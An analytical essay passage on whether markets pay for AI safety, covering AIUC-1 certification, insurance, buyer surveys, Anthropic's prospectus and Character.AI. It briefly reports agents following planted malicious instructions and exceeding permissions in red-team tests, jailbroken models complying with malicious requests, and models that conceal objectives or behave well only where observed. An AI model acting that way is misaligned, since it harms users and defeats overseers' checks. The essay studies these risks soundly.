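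AIUC launched its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Certification works roughly as follows:

1. The company selling the agent decides which agent to certify and chooses an auditor that AIUC has accredited.
2. The auditor checks policies and controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises this service, and Schellman was the first firm that AIUC accredited.
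3. AIUC attacks the agent in simulations to find out whether it leaks data, obeys malicious instructions or exceeds its permissions.
4. AIUC reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. The auditor returns every year, and AIUC repeats its tests every quarter.

In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay a refund without authority. The seller would have to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools and cannot exceed set limits, and that the system logs every action. The seller could also require a person to approve sensitive payments. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data. The bank using the agent would see the results and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

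The certificate can also help a seller get insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what its voice agents do when customers deploy them. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Insurers will need several years of claims to tell whether agents that pass cause fewer losses than agents that don't.

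These tests are fairly concrete, and repeating them every quarter partly addresses the problem that findings go out of date. Zeltser sees other weaknesses. AIUC-1 does not define an agent, so the seller could certify a narrow version of its product while customers use a broader one. The seller also picks its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so a lenient certificate could bring it more insurance business. Its founders reply that AIUC would bear losses if a certified agent caused harm. This reply is more convincing if AIUC keeps much of the risk than if it passes most of it to other insurers.

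Certificates can attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did not keep enough of them out. AIUC-1 is much more demanding than TRUSTe's seal was, but an AI agent with a doubtful reputation would still benefit more from certification than an agent that buyers already trusted.

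Even a rigorous certificate covers only part of what a buyer needs to know. As AIUC told the Board, an assessment of the underlying model cannot show that a bank has configured its own agent safely. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model. The bank would therefore need both kinds of assurance, and a single shared audit would save it less work than the adoption argument implies.

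### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers have moved both to cover AI risks and to exclude them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Two months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. A business with such a clause in its policy would have to bear the excluded losses itself or buy separate cover.

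Insurers sell specialised cover for some of these losses. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than the insurer expected. If a chatbot's accuracy dropped from 95% to 85%, for instance, the buyer could claim for the resulting losses. The insurer needs somebody to measure accuracy beforehand, so such a policy creates demand for independent testing.

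Insurers offer AI developers limited cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic has warned potential shareholders that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

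Insurance therefore rewards the prevention of failures that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for.

### What large buyers require

Corporate buyers have long asked software suppliers for security audits. Many expect a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines how a supplier protects its customers' data. The AIUC-1 certification aims to cover risks from AI agents that SOC 2 does not. LRQA, an inspection company that works with AIUC, names three business software companies, UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs, as early adopters. But Zeltser writes that the clearest reason for a seller to get certified "would be buyers asking for it", which suggests that few buyers were insisting on it yet.

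The US government already makes some purchases depend on outside checks. A commercial cloud service normally needs authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP before federal agencies put government data in it, and FedRAMP has traditionally required an independent assessor to test the service's security. The assessor looks for threats to the government's own data.

Federal rules on AI itself require less. A White House memorandum of April 2025 directed agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to assess its effects. Another, in December 2025, directed them to obtain documents such as a model or system card from suppliers of language models. Neither required an independent audit of how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Agencies could add that requirement to their contracts without a new law, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that they do so.

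### What people pay for assurance

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as human oversight or independent checks. But while 66% used AI regularly, only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

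Programmers are using AI more but trusting it less. In the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, the share using AI tools or planning to rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. This is evidence against a simple version of the argument that distrust keeps people from using AI, although programmers can usually check AI's work and so may need less trust than a patient or a bank customer would.

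Experiments with other products give a better idea of how much people will pay for safety. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice and Willingness to Pay*, had about 3,000 people choose between internet-connected devices such as cameras and televisions. Participants preferred devices with a security label, and for two of the label designs they were willing to pay as much for security as for extra features. However, the choices were hypothetical, and people tend to overstate what they would pay when they don't have to spend the money.

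Janice Tsai, Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Alessandro Acquisti studied real purchases in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011). Participants shopped with their own credit cards, using a search engine that showed some of them how well each shop protected their privacy. Those who saw clear ratings tended to choose more protective shops and paid about 60 cents extra on a purchase of about $15.

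AI buyers may not pay the same premium. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A 4% premium on that would be about $670 million, enough to pay for more than 100 deep audits at $5 million each. But if the company delayed a model for safety and lost 10% of the quarter's sales, it would lose about $1.7 billion. A modest premium could therefore easily pay for an audit but not make up for the sales lost if the auditors recommended a delay.

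The premium might also shrink as more developers were audited. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (2015), by Daniel Elfenbein, Raymond Fisman and Brian McManus, compared nearly identical eBay listings from sellers with and without a "top rated seller" badge. The badge increased sales most where few other sellers had one and for sellers with short track records. If AI is similar, the first audited developer would gain more than the fifth, and an unknown start-up would gain more than OpenAI. Once every developer had been audited, the main incentive to continue would be to avoid being the only one without an audit.

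### Anthropic's sales and its prospectus

Anthropic is a useful test case because it markets itself as the safety-conscious developer and has done well with businesses. Dario Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety work and building models that businesses want, since they "value trust and reliability". *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 11,900 of Anthropic's customers exceed $100,000.

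Anthropic's success has other plausible causes, though. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Programming is probably another reason. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that the company received 40% of business spending on access to language models and 54% of spending on coding. Programmers choose a model mainly for how well it writes code, which they can judge for themselves.

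Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz blames a strong rival model from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, and problems with data retention in another model, Fable. This hints that customers were not paying mainly for Anthropic's commitment to preventing catastrophe, because a few disappointing models would then have mattered less. The complaint about data retention does suggest that they care about their own confidentiality.

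Sales figures alone can't separate the effect of safety measures from the effects of quality, price and salesmanship. A stronger test would use bidding records in which a buyer compared two equally capable models and wrote down why it chose one.

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale gives another indication of how much the company thinks investors value safety. Its cover explains that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But in Mowshowitz's reading, the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tries to sound as normal as possible. If Anthropic expected investors to pay more for its shares because of such sacrifices, it would have reason to emphasise them. However, the tone may reflect legal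 caution more than strategy, since promising too much in a prospectus invites lawsuits.

Investors have reason to care about failures that would cost Anthropic money. By Nolan's count, about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's IPO prospectus cover risk factors, including models acting outside the company's control and models concealing their objectives. The prospectus is about investors' losses because securities law protects people who might buy the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

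### When buyers chose something else

The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies have adopted Chinese models with downloadable weights because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

These companies had access to a public warning from September 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.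 Chinese models still spread, which worried the committee chairs a year later.

This is good evidence that buyers will accept somewhat less safety for a lower price. It does not show that they ignore their own safety, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers does not have to send confidential data to a developer. Some may also have added their own protections against planted instructions. Buyers would worry less about the 94% figure, since it mostly concerns harm to other people.

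ChatGPT's growth is weaker evidence. Its weekly users rose by about half, from more than 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms, as well as suits from several states. Google's Gemini app grew by a similar proportion over about the same period, from 650 million to 1 billion monthly users, so the lawsuits do not seem to have slowed ChatGPT's growth much relative to its main rival's. But ChatGPT might have grown faster without the lawsuits, and most people can use it without paying, so user numbers are a poor measure of safety's financial value.

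The Pentagon, a large buyer, penalised Anthropic for limiting how its models could be used. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

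The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding what the government could do with a product, not to reliability, which it presumably wants as much as anyone. The case therefore shows that the premium can be negative for safeguards that protect people from the buyer, but it provides little evidence about safety audits in general.

Some consumers took the opposite side. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps at the end of February, and TechCrunch reported an estimate that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in one day after OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. These people changed their behavior over a principle that mostly protects others. But a large percentage increase in one day can still involve few users, and ChatGPT's user numbers continued to grow over the year.

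### The price Character.AI paid

Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, shows that harm can be expensive. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and in November 2025 it stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December, a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, around 3% of the earlier valuation.

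That decline had other causes besides the lawsuits. Google had hired the company's founders in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and larger developers offered competing chatbots. The company also lost users when it barred minors from its main product, so a safety measure may have contributed to its losses. Bankruptcy filings might eventually show how much the company spent on legal claims and how much revenue it lost for other reasons.

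Even so, the case supports the view that markets and courts can punish some kinds of carelessness. The alleged victims were identifiable users, and their parents could sue a particular company. OpenAI faces comparable allegations, but its business is far larger, so it can more easily pay legal fees and damages that could bankrupt a small company.

### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone

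Most of this evidence fits a distinction between private safety, which protects the person or company who pays for it, and public safety, which protects everyone whether or not they pay.

A safeguard that reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000 is worth $100 million a year to the world. A company that would bear a hundred-thousandth of the loss gains $1,000 a year from the safeguard, and it gains this even if it buys from a rival developer and leaves other customers to fund the safeguard. Now suppose a second safeguard reduces the chance that an AI agent destroys $5 million of the company's records by 1 in 1,000. That is worth $5,000 to the company, but only if it buys the safer agent. The company would therefore pay up to $5,000 for the second safeguard and probably nothing for the first.

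| Safety measure | Who is harmed without it | Buyer's reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping customers' data confidential | The buyer and its customers | Strong |
| Keeping an agent within its permissions | The buyer, and outsiders if the agent attacks other systems | Strong for the buyer's own systems |
| Refusing to help make bioweapons | The public | Weak, and mistaken refusals are annoying |
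| Protecting model weights from theft | The developer and the public | Weak |
| Checking unreleased models for hidden aims | The public | Weak |

AIUC-1, a standard meant to reassure buyers, follows this pattern. Only two of its more than 50 controls are in its society area. *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, by the software company Aguardic, describes one against misuse for cyberattacks and one against catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society areas, so buyers should check what testing took place.

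Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit for choosing a supplier can be lighter than one that must support a commitment between parties who distrust each other. They warn that a single standard for both would make audits too weak for some purposes or too burdensome for others. If customers pay for most audits, developers will have more reason to buy the lighter kind.

People sometimes pay to protect strangers. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports an experiment in 26 American grocery stores. Sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a generic one. Customers kept buying the more expensive coffee when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%. A company's purchasing department is likely to be less generous than someone choosing coffee, and the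 benefit promised by Fair Trade is simpler than a lower risk of losing control of AI.

Some large buyers and investors have broader interests. A government buying on behalf of 4% of the world's population could count $4 million of the $100 million annual benefit as a gain to its own citizens. A fund that owns shares in most large companies would lose heavily in a global disaster, whichever developer caused it. Both could reasonably demand safeguards that an ordinary customer would not pay for, although the Pentagon's example is discouraging.

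The better hope may be that safety work done for customers also protects the public. Work that stops an agent from exceeding its permissions in a customer's accounts may also make it less likely to break into other systems. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that would have bothered customers and that could become dangerous in a more capable model. However, if a developer trains a model only until customers stop complaining, the model may behave well only where customers can see it. Somebody would still need to check its behaviour elsewhere, and customers have little reason to pay for that.

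### Whether assurance increases the total risk

If certificates persuade more people to use AI, total harm could rise even as each use gets safer. Suppose people give AI 100 million tasks a year and one in a million goes seriously wrong, causing 100 incidents. A certified product fails half as often. If it attracts 150 million new tasks and replaces none of the old ones, total incidents rise to 175. If it takes over 60 million of the existing tasks and attracts 40 million new ones, they fall to 90. The outcome depends on whether certification mostly draws customers from riskier products or brings in people who would not otherwise use AI.

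Aviation is an encouraging precedent, because safer flying brought more passengers, whose fares helped to pay for better aircraft. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Passenger numbers rose perhaps tenfold, but total deaths still fell by around three-quarters because the risk had fallen 39-fold.

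Airlines could learn from each crash, and no crash threatened the whole population. AI certification could also fail in many places at once. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If thousands of companies used agents that had passed the same flawed test, one undiscovered weakness could affect them all.

Developing AI also creates risks, and these grow with a developer's research budget even if its products become safer. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A premium for reliable customer-service agents could therefore help fund the research that other safety experts worry about most.

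Supporters of Anthropic can reply that the money would otherwise go to a less careful developer. This defence is reasonable if the sales come from rivals and the company uses some of its advantage to be more cautious. A check of one product would not show whether either condition holds. An audit of the whole company could also examine the research that customers' money funds, even if the audit began as a way to reassure those customers.
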